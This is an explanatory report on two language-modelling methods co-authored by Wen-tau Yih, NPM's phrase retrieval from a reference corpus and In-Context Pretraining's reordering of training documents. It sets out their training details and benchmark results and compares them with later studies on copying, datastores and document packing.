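# Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling and In-Context Pretraining, Two Methods Co-authored by Wen-tau Yih

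## Knowledge stored in a model and knowledge looked up in text

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible piece of text is, given the text around it. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine those estimates, and a model that relies on its weights alone is limited to what training stored in them. The alternative is for the model to draw on text while it runs, which two papers by researchers at Meta, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI pursue in different ways. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces NPM, a model that fills a blank in a sentence by retrieving a phrase from a stored body of text. *In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) keeps an ordinary model and reorders its training data so that related documents appear together.

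Wen-tau (Scott) Yih, a research scientist at Meta, is fifth of seven authors on the NPM paper and eleventh of twelve on the In-Context Pretraining paper, so this report attributes the papers' claims to the teams. It takes Yih's own views from a 2023 talk and a personal web page.

### How a language model predicts a word

Language models read text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary, which developers fix before training starts.

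In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over billions of tokens and adjust its weights to make the correct token more likely each time. In an example from *Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Zettlemoyer, 2026), a set of teaching slides by a co-author of both papers, the training text contains the sentence "The capital city of Ontario is Toronto", and the model has to supply the last word at test time. A model that relies only on its weights to do this is parametric. A nonparametric model also has weights, but its predictions depend directly on stored data as well, which its operators can replace or enlarge without retraining. Usage varies, and *Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Yih co-authored, calls models that combine weights with outside data semi-parametric.

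Left-to-right models, the kind behind chatbots, predict each token from the tokens before it. Masked models fill in blanks and use the text on both sides. Either way the last step is normally a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

p(w | x) = exp(h · e_w) / Σ_{v ∈ V} exp(h · e_v)

Here x is the surrounding text, and h is a dense vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes to represent x. Each token w in the vocabulary V has a learned vector e_w of the same length. The product h · e_w measures how well the token fits, the exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. The model therefore assigns some probability to every token in V and none to anything outside it.

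The formula also limits the scores a model can assign. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used vectors of 1,024 numbers and, in most experiments, a vocabulary of about 29,000 tokens. A table of scores for every context and every token then has rank 1,024 at most, so the 29,000 scores cannot all vary freely from one context to the next. Min and colleagues cite this loss of expressive power as one reason to drop the softmax.

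### Why rare names are hard

*Thessaloniki* takes four tokens, and the Korean bridge name 반포대교 takes twelve. A left-to-right model has to predict every token correctly in turn, so if each of four tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole name has a probability of 0.24. A masked model normally fills one blank with one token, and Min and colleagues note that existing masked models cannot fill a blank of unknown length without further training.

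Rare names also seldom appear in the training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects accuracy on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from ten documents to ten thousand. The rare questions were probably not harder in themselves, because people given the background text did best on them. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents before the removal, which makes a causal link likely. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the team estimated that a model would need more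 than 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions.

That extrapolation has turned out to be a poor account of what large models store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storage from access. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. When it generated intermediate reasoning before answering, recall rose by 20 points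 for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

So the strongest models now have trouble recalling rare facts rather than storing them, at least when the facts appear in Wikipedia. This difficulty still shows in what they write. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers scored 0.74–0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known entities and 0.50–0.63 on obscure ones, and the smaller Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on well-known entities as on obscure ones. The pattern did not fully hold in *Beyond Questions* (2026), where GPT-5.4 produced more of the known facts about popular entities than about obscure ones (0.47 against 0.34), but a smaller share of its statements about the popular ones was correct (0.62 against 0.69). Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the facts regardless of popularity.

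### Two ways to add text to a model

Before a model can use outside text, a retrieval system has to find the relevant passages. BM25, a standard method that grew out of research begun in the 1970s, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to words that few passages contain. A query that names Thessaloniki will therefore retrieve passages that name it too. A newer method uses a neural network to turn each query and passage into a dense vector, then finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. This can match a question to a passage that expresses the same idea in different words.

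*With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that dense retrievers do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities and generalize mainly to entities that were common in their training data. Looking up text with a dense retriever can therefore bring back part of the problem with rare names that lookup is meant to solve.

The most common way to use retrieved passages is retrieve-and-generate, in which the system places them in the model's input, next to the question, and the model writes the answer. Yih co-authored the 2020 paper that gave this approach its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation. The approach needs no change to the model. When Kandpal and colleagues added the top three Wikipedia paragraphs ranked by BM25 to each question, accuracy improved at every level of rarity, and most on rare facts, which models answer least accurately from their weights alone.

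Retrieved text influences the final prediction, but the model still computes that prediction from its weights, through the same softmax. Min and colleagues argue that this makes the model unlikely to produce rare or unseen tokens. The model can also write things the passages do not support, or make mistakes when a passage is irrelevant. Longer inputs require more computation.

A second approach brings stored text in at the other end, where the model makes its prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues called theirs kNN-LM, for "k nearest neighbours". They ran a trained left-to-right model once over a collection of text and, at every position, saved a pair: the dense vector for the words so far, and the token that came next. The result is a datastore with one entry per token. At test time the system computes the vector f(x) for the current text x and fetches the stored pairs (k_i, v_i) whose vectors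 lie nearest, 1,024 of them in the experiments. The tokens in those pairs vote, and closer neighbours count for more:

p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ_{i : v_i = y} exp(−d(k_i, f(x)))

where d is the distance between two vectors. A token that none of the neighbours contains gets zero. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.01 and the neighbours give it 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the mixture gives it about 0.21. The researchers tuned λ on held-out text and found that 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when the model was applied to a new kind of text.

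On WikiText-103, a standard test set drawn from Wikipedia, the mixture cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. Another experiment is more relevant to whether lookup can replace memorizing. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of about 3 billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. In the individual cases the team examined, the datastore helped most with factual knowledge, names and near-duplicates of training sentences. Predicting near-duplicates is closer to copying than to knowledge, and perplexity does not measure whether a model answers questions correctly. Still, the second experiment is good evidence that a model can represent a context well without having memorized what follows it.

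kNN-LM has two costs that matter for NPM. The datastore grows with every token of text, so it is much bigger than an index of passages. And the system still produces one vocabulary token at a time, which means that a name like *Thessaloniki* takes four separate predictions. Min and colleagues describe NPM as an extreme version of this approach, with the model's own distribution removed and whole phrases as the unit of retrieval.

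### What fills the context window

Retrieve-and-generate depends on how well a model uses the text in its context window, the text it can attend to at once. Pretraining gives it less practice at this than the size of the window suggests. Shi and colleagues trained models with windows of 8,192 tokens on 235 million web documents totalling 306 billion tokens. The documents averaged about 1,300 tokens, so roughly six fit in each window.

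The standard way to fill the window is packing. Developers shuffle the documents, join them end to end and cut the result into pieces of the right length. A recipe may come before a court ruling, so the model processes the recipe as it predicts the ruling, which takes computation but doesn't help the prediction. Shi and colleagues point out that random packing offers no more to learn from than training on each document separately. The model has a long window but sees few cases in which one document helps to predict another, as a retrieved document should in retrieve-and-generate. In-Context Pretraining reorders the documents to supply such cases.

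### Yih's case for external knowledge

Yih gave a keynote on February 13, 2023 at KnowledgeNLP, a workshop at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. The slides, titled *Efficient & Scalable NLP through Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, begin with the cost of training large language models. By the estimates Yih quoted, training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single GPU of the day and cost about $4.6 million, and training Google's larger PaLM would cost about $17 million. Yih asked whether an external store could hold the knowledge "instead of cramming knowledge into parameters".

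Yih listed three advantages of a model with a datastore: it needs fewer parameters for memorizing, its users can more easily trace a prediction to a source, and its operators can update or extend the datastore without retraining the model. As an example of the last point, Yih's abstract for the talk said that none of the large models at the time could answer questions about COVID-19, because their training text was several years old.

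When a model retrieves a passage and then generates an answer, the passage shows what text the model was given, but the answer may still have come from the model's weights. The source is easier to trace when the model takes the prediction itself from the stored text, as NPM does.

The larger goal, which Yih called aspirational, is a core model that fits on a single GPU, fetches whatever else it needs, and performs comparably to the largest models available. The evidence in Yih's talk falls short of that goal, and it comes from two other systems, REPLUG and RA-CM3, rather than NPM. RA-CM3, which has 2.7 billion parameters, generates images and captions with the help of retrieved examples. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it scored 16.9, against 25.8 for the same model without retrieval and 28 for OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter DALL-E. Google's Parti, with 20 billion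 parameters and 40 times as many training images, did much better, scoring 7.2.

A year later, the position paper *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made the case more broadly, arguing that models with retrieval should replace parametric ones as the next generation. Yih was the last of its seven authors. The paper added a complaint to those in his talk, that developers cannot easily remove a particular text, such as a copyrighted or private one, from a trained model, whereas they can delete it from a datastore.

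They explained why this had not happened yet. Retrieval helped a great deal with factual questions but only marginally with reasoning, perhaps because the passages most similar to a problem are often not the ones that help solve it. Searching billions of vectors could take hundreds of GPUs or prohibitive amounts of memory. They also conceded that retrieval might not completely stop models from making things up.

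In the paper, Asai and colleagues group NPM with designs that retrieve at the output, which often predict text better than retrieve-and-generate designs but need a far larger index. They cite In-Context Pretraining as a way to make models better at using retrieved text without changing the model or the training pipeline.

Yih's web page now lists multi-agent systems and memory for automated research as the current focus, especially systems that learn from their own experiments. Yih connects this to the earlier work on retrieval and factuality by aiming to ground such systems in the scientific literature.

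## How NPM fills a blank by retrieving a phrase

NPM uses an encoder and a reference corpus in place of a softmax. The encoder is a neural network that turns text into dense vectors, and the reference corpus is the text NPM searches for a phrase to fill the blank.

### Finding the phrase

The encoder first processes the whole reference corpus and produces one vector for each token. A masked model reads the text on both sides of a token, so the token's vector also reflects its context, and the word "cheap" gets different vectors in different reviews. To save space, Min and colleagues represent a phrase by the vectors of its first and last tokens, a shortcut from earlier work on question answering. Each token begins many phrases of different lengths, so storing a separate vector for every phrase would take far more space.

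Suppose the sentence is "Hagios Demetrios is located in", followed by a blank. NPM puts two special tokens in the blank, and the encoder computes a vector for each. NPM uses one vector, q_start, to find the token that begins the answer, and the other, q_end, to find the token that ends it. The same pair can retrieve a one-token word or all four tokens of *Thessaloniki*, so the length of the answer does not have to be set in advance.

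The similarity of two vectors is their product, scaled by the number of entries m in each:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / √m

The score of a phrase v is a sum over every place where it occurs in the corpus:

score(v) = Σ_{i ≤ j : c_i…c_j = v} [exp(sim(q_start, c_i)) + exp(sim(q_end, c_j))]

Here i and j are the positions of the first and last tokens of one occurrence of the phrase, and inside sim, c_i and c_j are those tokens' vectors. The phrase with the highest score fills the blank. The numbers below are invented to show how the sum works.

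| Occurrence | Similarity at start | Similarity at end | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 2.5 | 1 | 12.2 + 2.7 = 14.9 |
| Thessaloniki, in one article | 2 | 2 | 7.4 + 7.4 = 14.8 |
| Thessaloniki, in another article | 1 | 1 | 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4 |

Athens has the best single occurrence, but Thessaloniki wins by 20.2 to 14.9 because its two occurrences add up.

The sum gives a higher score to an answer that several passages support, but also to any phrase that is common. An occurrence with a similarity of zero at both ends still contributes 2, so eight irrelevant mentions of some other city would outscore Athens in this example. In practice, most such mentions never enter the sum, because NPM fetches only the k tokens nearest to q_start and the k nearest to q_end, with k set to 4,096 in the classification tests. It reads forward from each start and backward from each end, up to a maximum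 length, and scores only the phrases it collects this way. For questions about facts, the team narrowed the search further by first using BM25 to pick three passages.

NPM can fill a blank only with a phrase that appears in its corpus, so it can't return even a famous name if the corpus lacks it. A single occurrence can be enough, even if the phrase never appeared in the encoder's training data.

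### Training with the batch in place of the corpus

Min and colleagues started from RoBERTa large, a masked model with 354 million parameters, and trained it further so that its vectors would work for this kind of search. Training it directly on the task, by hiding a phrase and having the model find the same phrase elsewhere in the corpus, would take far too much computation. Each training step changes the encoder, and therefore all the vectors, so billions of tokens would have to be encoded again every time.

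During training, the model searches the batch instead of the full corpus. A batch is the set of text sequences that a model processes together in one training step, here 512 sequences of up to 256 tokens each. The model has to find a phrase hidden in one sequence among the others, so the team masked only spans that also occur in another sequence of the same batch. In their example, they mask "2010", "the Seattle Seahawks" and "to the" in an article on the 2010 American football season, and all three appear in a second sequence. Two special tokens replace each span, whatever its length, as at test time.

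The team masked about 15% of the text, in spans of random length that were mostly short. To keep very common phrases from dominating, they masked any given span at most ten times per batch.

The training objective is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart. For the start of a span, the positives P are the tokens that begin the same span in other sequences, and the negatives N are all the other tokens in those sequences. The loss for the start is:

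−log [ Σ_{y ∈ P} exp(sim(q_start, y)) / Σ_{y ∈ P ∪ N} exp(sim(q_start, y)) ]

The model computes the same loss for the end of the span, using q_end and the tokens that finish the span, and adds it to the loss for the start. The end loss is 1.39 when the positives hold a quarter of the total weight and 0.29 when they hold three quarters. The formula resembles a softmax, but the candidates are individual occurrences of tokens, and they change with every batch.

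Identical phrases don't always make useful training matches. "2010" in an article about football has little to do with "2010" in an article about an election, and treating them as equivalent would teach the model to ignore context. Min and colleagues reduced this problem by filling each batch with sequences from the same document where they could, so that repeated phrases usually occur in similar contexts. This also makes the negatives harder, since the model has to distinguish the Seahawks from other teams in the same article. Earlier work had used BM25 to group related text, but building a BM25 index over billions of tokens would have taken too much computation.

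The team trained NPM on 13 billion tokens of unlabeled text from English Wikipedia and English news. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 32 GPUs, with 131,072 tokens per batch, which is about one pass through the data.

### Matching the sense of a word

NPM can also classify text by filling in a blank. To decide whether a review is positive or negative, the researchers append "It was" and a blank, then check whether the retrieved words belong to a positive list (such as "great" and "awesome") or a negative one (such as "terrible" and "broken"). The scoring is slightly different for classification, because NPM divides the start and end similarities by 5 and adds them inside a single exponential. Dividing by 5 shrinks the differences between good and mediocre matches, so the number of matches counts for more.

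Min and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two reviews that contain the word "cheap", which means inexpensive in one and badly made in the other. RoBERTa classified both reviews as positive. NPM classified both correctly, and for the positive one it retrieved "10/10, would buy this cheap awesome gaming headset again." In another example, a variant of NPM that retrieves single tokens distinguished three meanings of "torch" (an infection, a light and a software library), while RoBERTa assigned all three sentences to health. The authors picked these examples, which illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it works.

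The measurement comes from nine classification datasets covering topics, sentiment, subjectivity and whether one sentence follows from another. All the models were tested zero-shot, without labelled examples.

| Model | Size relative to NPM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NPM | 1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 with kNN-LM | 2.2 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3 with calibration | 500 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3 | 500 | 60.2 |
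| GPT-2, retrieval only | 2.2 | 49.3 |

Calibration corrects for how likely each label word is in general. It helped GPT-3 greatly, which suggests that much of GPT-3's poor performance came from how the test extracted its answers.

NPM beat RoBERTa on eight of the nine datasets, though only narrowly on some, and it had the best score of all the models on four, all about films. The gap between the two averages does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because NPM, unlike RoBERTa, had 100,000 extra training steps and a reference corpus chosen for each kind of task, such as Amazon and film reviews for sentiment. The low score for GPT-2 with retrieval alone shows that a datastore is not enough by itself. GPT-2 was not trained to produce vectors for search, and it uses only the text before the blank.

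On the two datasets with published figures for comparison, Min and colleagues conclude that NPM falls behind GPT-3 models at least 19 times its size once those models are given four labelled examples. The individual scores are more mixed. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, NPM scored 87.2. With four examples, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 92.9 and the largest scored 95.5, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 86.9 at best. On AG News, a test of news topics, the only four-example figures for models that large are for the biggest GPT-3, which scored 85.9 with calibration and 61.0 without, against 74.5 for NPM. Ordinary fine-tuning also beat NPM on SST-2, where RoBERTa scored 95.0 after training on the full training set.

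### What the datastore costs

NPM has few parameters, but its datastore is large. The datastore for English Wikipedia, at 810 million tokens, took 70GB of RAM and 1.4TB of disk. The disk space comes to roughly 1,700 bytes per token, compared with a few bytes per token as text.

The search also takes time. On a subjectivity test with a small corpus of 15 million tokens, NPM handled 7.6 examples a second on one GPU, compared with 36.4 for RoBERTa. NPM is still fast compared with the much larger models it competes with. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 4.5 questions a second, while OPT 6.7B, an open left-to-right model, answered 0.12 with retrieved passages and about the same accuracy.

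Removing the softmax saves memory in training. Min and colleagues say that doubling the vocabulary would increase RoBERTa's training memory by 50% but would not increase NPM's. They did not test whether a larger vocabulary improves NPM.

NPM's most serious restriction is that it can't generate free text. It can only fill a blank in an existing sentence, and Min and colleagues left text generation to future work.

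### Writing with retrieved phrases

Another team, Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023), was already working on generation. Their Copy Generator, presented in *Copy Is All You Need*, writes a passage by copying one word or phrase after another from a text collection. As with NPM, users can switch to a collection from another field without retraining. On WikiText-103, the Copy Generator produced better text than standard models in both automatic and human evaluations.

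Generating text by copying phrases raises a training problem that NPM avoids. A passage can be divided into phrases in many ways, and each phrase may occur in many documents, so there is no single correct sequence of copies to learn from. In NPM's training, the blank marks the phrase, and every matching occurrence in the batch counts as correct. *Retrieval is Accurate Generation* (2024) first divides the text by linguistic rules, then uses the model's own choices to improve the divisions. Accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 23.5% for a standard model to 36.3%. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, rose from 42.6 to 81.6.

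In *Flow of Spans*, Xue, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model on many divisions of the same sentence, so that it learns several ways to produce the same text. Its MAUVE score on WikiText-103 was 31.7, against 26.1 for the Copy Generator and 23.4 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. (The ordinary models' scores differ so much between these two papers that their MAUVE figures can't be compared.) When the researchers replaced the collection with legal text, the system wrote better legal prose than a model fine-tuned on that text, scoring 32.2 against 26.9. The evidence on knowledge is weaker, since accuracy on OpenbookQA rose only from 22.7% to 26.2%, and guessing among its four options would give 25%. These experiments used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in a strong modern model.

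Yih also co-authored *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents NEST, a method for adding phrase copying to existing chat models much larger than NPM, without further training. NEST first retrieves 40 passages with a mixture of BM25 and dense search. It computes token vectors for those passages only, so it doesn't have to store a vector for every token in the corpus. It then mixes the model's predictions with those of the nearest tokens, as kNN-LM does. When the match is strong enough, NEST proposes the words that follow the matched token in the source, checks them one by one against the mixed predictions, and cuts the phrase at the first rejected word.

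Accepting several words at once made Llama-2-Chat 70B generate text 1.8 times faster, despite the time spent on retrieval. In tests on questions and biographies, between 33% and 96% of the tokens came directly from the corpus, depending on the model and settings. Readers could trace each copied phrase to its document, which is close to the traceability Yih had argued for in 2023. Accuracy improved less with NEST than with retrieve-and-generate. On a factuality score for biographies, the 70B model went from 34.2 to 41.6 with NEST, to 52.9 with passages in its input, and to 59.2 with both. Li and colleagues point out that a phrase copied from the wrong passage is still an error.

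Ordinary language models do not always copy text correctly from their own input. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, scientific passages and code word for word. The models sometimes substituted a plausible but wrong token midway, or kept copying past the end. An add-on that decides when to start copying, how far to go and when to stop raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, on open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. NPM cannot substitute a wrong token midway because it retrieves the whole phrase, but it can still choose the wrong boundaries.

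Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, build copying into pretraining. Their models keep the softmax and add a second output that points to an earlier token in the context window. They tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and all learned faster with the addition. Their explanation supports the suspicion of the softmax that motivated NPM. Min and colleagues worried about which predictions a softmax can express, and Godey and Artzi find that it also blocks learning. In their small models, over 99% of the training signal's magnitude was lost on its way back through the softmax layer. In one test, each sequence repeated a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary small model predicted the symbol correctly 34% of the time, while the copying model solved the task.

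The copying output can also draw on documents that the rest of the model never attends to, using one stored vector per token. When the answer was hidden among 500 irrelevant paragraphs, models fine-tuned to work this way gave exactly the right answer to 34–38% of questions, using a fiftieth of the memory an ordinary model needs to hold the documents. The copying output copies one token at a time from text already supplied. As next steps, Godey and Artzi name whole phrases and external corpora, both of which NPM uses.

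### Replacing the datastore with a trained network

Other researchers have tried to reduce the storage needed. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that a kNN-LM datastore for WikiText-103 takes nearly 500GB even with the smallest GPT-2. It instead trains a compact network to imitate the search. The network takes the vector that would have gone to the datastore and outputs the probabilities that the nearest neighbours would have given.

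*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 207 billion tokens, about 250 times as many as in the Wikipedia text NPM used. To do this, they compressed each vector from 4,096 numbers to 256 and split the index into pieces that many GPUs could search in parallel. They used the search only to produce training targets, so the finished system needs no index. A 410-million-parameter model with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory attached averaged 37.3 on 17 benchmarks, matching a 12-billion-parameter model of the same family (37.2).

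Even a temporary datastore takes a lot of storage. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, calculate that it takes 8,652 bytes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose vectors are longer than NPM's. The datastore for about one sixty-fourth of English Wikipedia came to 602 GiB. They skip the datastore by letting the model read passages found with BM25 and training a memory to reproduce the passages' effect on the model's predictions, which cut the storage to 32 GiB. The average score on five question-answering datasets, which gives credit for partly correct answers, rose only slightly, from 32.8 to 34.5.

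These memories need fewer resources to run because they turn stored text back into weights, but they lose the easy editing and traceable answers of a datastore.

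## How in-context pretraining puts related documents together

In-Context Pretraining changes only the order in which a model reads its training documents. To reorder 235 million web documents, Shi and colleagues needed a fast way to find related documents and a way to place them together without using any document twice.

### Finding neighbours and removing duplicates

The team used Contriever, an existing dense retriever, to read the first 512 tokens of each document and average their vectors into one vector of 768 numbers. The similarity of two documents is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

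s(d_i, d_j) = E(d_i) · E(d_j) / (‖E(d_i)‖ ‖E(d_j)‖)

Here E(d) is the vector for document d. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each document, the system retrieves the 10 most similar ones.

Checking every pair of documents would require almost 30 quadrillion comparisons, so the search is approximate. It divides the vectors into 32,768 groups and searches only 64 of them for each document. It also compresses the vectors, which shrinks the index from about 720GB to 62GB. The search can therefore miss a close match. It also compares long documents only by their openings.

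A search for similar documents also finds near-copies, which are common on the web. If two near-copies are in the same context window, the model can predict the second by copying the first. Shi and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they used the similarity scores to remove duplicates before ordering the remaining documents.

### One path through the documents

The simplest way to fill a window is to take a document and add its nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues call this kNN and use it as a baseline. With this method, a document that is a neighbour of many others can appear in many windows. Each repeat takes the place of a new document in training, and the model may overfit to the repeated documents.

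In-Context Pretraining instead looks for a single path that visits every document once. It treats the documents as points in a graph and links two of them if either is among the other's 10 nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight, the similarity of the two documents. The best path is the one with the highest total weight, a variant of the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast way to solve such problems exactly, so the team used a greedy algorithm:

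1. Start at an unvisited document with the fewest links.
2. Move to the most similar unvisited neighbour, and repeat.
3. When no unvisited neighbour remains, jump to another unvisited document with the fewest links, and continue from there.

Documents with few links go first because they are the most likely to have no unvisited neighbours left if the path reaches them later.

For example, five documents might have links with weights A–B (0.9), B–C (0.8), A–C (0.6) and D–E (0.7). D and E have one link each and the others have two, so the algorithm starts at D or E. If it picks D, it moves to E, which has no unvisited neighbours. It then jumps to A, B or C, which tie for the fewest links. If it jumps to A, it moves next to B, because A–B has a higher weight than A–C, and ends at C. The order is D, E, A, B, C, with a total weight of 2.4, the highest possible for these links.

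The last step joins the documents in this order and cuts the result into windows. If each window holds three documents, the first contains D, E and A, and the second contains B and C. This separates A from B, its closest match, and puts it with two unrelated documents. The experiments used windows that hold about six documents, so the cuts separate a smaller share of consecutive documents. The path is also based only on similarity between consecutive documents, so the topic can drift within a window.

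(The pseudocode in the paper has "arg min" where the algorithm chooses the next document, which would send it from A to C, the less similar neighbour. The paper's text describes a move to the neighbour with the highest weight, as above.)

Sorting the documents takes much less compute than training. The search took 6 hours on 32 GPUs and building the path took 12 hours on 20 CPUs, while training the largest model took nine days on 128 GPUs. The search used about 0.7% as many GPU-hours as the training, not counting the time to compute the document vectors.

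### Gains over random order

Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same 306 billion tokens. At each size, they compared their model, ICLM, with one trained on randomly packed documents and one trained with kNN packing. They trained all three for the same number of steps.

ICLM had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia, scientific papers and books at every model size, and its lead held steady or grew with size. kNN packing did no better than random packing. The test documents were in random order, like the random baseline's training data, so the test did not favour ICLM.

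The team tested the main design choices on 1.5-billion-parameter models, using perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Training data | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random order | 8.2 |
| Documents from the same one of 11,000 clusters | 7.9 |
| Linked documents (the full method) | 7.3 |
| Linked documents, duplicates kept | 8.3 |

The model made better predictions when the documents placed together were more closely related. Grouping documents by broad topic gave only a third of the gain. Removing duplicates was essential, since without that step perplexity rose from 7.3 to 8.3, slightly worse than with random order. The paper's text calls this change a "significant decrease in perplexity", but the figures show an increase, which means worse predictions.

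The team also tested in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. With 32 labelled examples, the 7-billion-parameter ICLM averaged 71.3% on seven text classification datasets, compared with 66.0% for random packing and 61.8% for kNN packing. It beat both on every dataset, and its lead over random packing ranged from 1.6 points on offensive tweets to 9.5 on film reviews. ICLM also did better at reading comprehension and at answering questions from retrieved passages.

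Shi and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning to read and reason across document boundaries. The perplexity result fits this explanation less well than the others do, because randomly ordered test documents give a model little to connect.

### Connecting documents or removing distraction

Random packing might also do harm. When a recipe comes before a court ruling, the model has to learn to ignore the recipe when predicting the ruling, and it may not learn this fully. Related documents would then help partly because they interfere less. If so, preventing the model from attending to other documents should also help, even without sorting them.

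Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this idea with intra-document masking. Several documents still share a window, but the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in the same document:

P(window) = Π_i Π_j P(d_ij | d_i1, …, d_i(j−1))

Here d_ij is the j-th token of document i. Under standard training, the model would also see all the documents before document i.

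The team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. They compared masking with three kinds of packing: random, random within one source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub), and related. For related packing, they used BM25 to choose each next document from a pool of 3,072, which builds a chain much like Shi and colleagues' path but from a smaller choice. The results for windows of 8,192 tokens were:

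| Test | Random | Same source | Related | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.07 | 8.85 | 8.29 | 8.08 |
| Classification from examples | 62.4 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Closed-book questions | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Questions with text supplied | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 33.2 |

(The paper gives 34.54 for related packing in the last row, which would put it ahead of masking, but the six scores behind that average come to 32.71.)

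Related packing beat random packing on all four measures, which supports Shi and colleagues' main finding with a different retriever and different data. But masking did better still. The perplexity test somewhat favours masking because it presents each document alone, as in the masked model's training, but the other tests don't have this bias. Although the masked model had never used one document to predict another, it was the best at learning from a series of examples and, on average, at using supplied text.

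The largest gap is on closed-book questions, which a model answers from its weights alone. Masking raised the score by more than a third over random packing, while related packing barely changed it. With windows of 2,048 tokens, the gap between masking and related packing nearly disappeared (11.6 versus 11.3), perhaps because a short window holds fewer distractions.

Related packing did score better on some tasks. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one document, it scored 14.5 with long windows, against 12.6 for masking, and 10.3 with short windows, against 8.3. This is the best evidence in the study that models learn something from seeing related documents together. With short windows, related packing also did better in classification (70.9 against 70.5), on both sets of questions with retrieved passages, and in perplexity on one collection of web pages. These leads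 are small, and classification scores in particular varied with the choice of examples, by more than ten points on some datasets.

To test for distraction directly, Zhao and colleagues joined two unrelated documents and measured how much of a model's attention went to the first while it processed the second. In models trained without masking, the share was still 45–52% after 256 tokens of the second document. Related packing reduced this share, and masking reduced it most. The team also considered whether related packing helps by making rare words recur within a window, which earlier research had linked to in-context learning. By their measure, words recurred about as much in the masked model's training text as in same-source packing, but the masked model classified text much better, so recurrence alone can't explain the gains.

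Shi and colleagues had no masked baseline, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from learning across documents and how much from reduced distraction. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that reduced distraction accounts for much of it, but they did not test the path algorithm or train a model as large as the 7-billion-parameter ICLM. In a small trial with 300-million-parameter models, they built chains with Contriever, the retriever Shi and colleagues used, and reached a perplexity of 13.7, compared with 12.5 for BM25, 12.4 for masking and 15.5 for random packing.

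A later experiment gives more evidence that models learn across documents. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned them to answer questions that combine facts from several articles, without giving them any supporting text. Packing two articles listed for the same question together raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on HotpotQA from 58.6% to 63.7%. When the team blocked attention between the articles, accuracy was 61.2%, so about half the gain remained. With a batch twice as large, packing raised accuracy from 60.1% to 65.7%, and blocking attention removed almost all of that gain, leaving accuracy at 60.3%.

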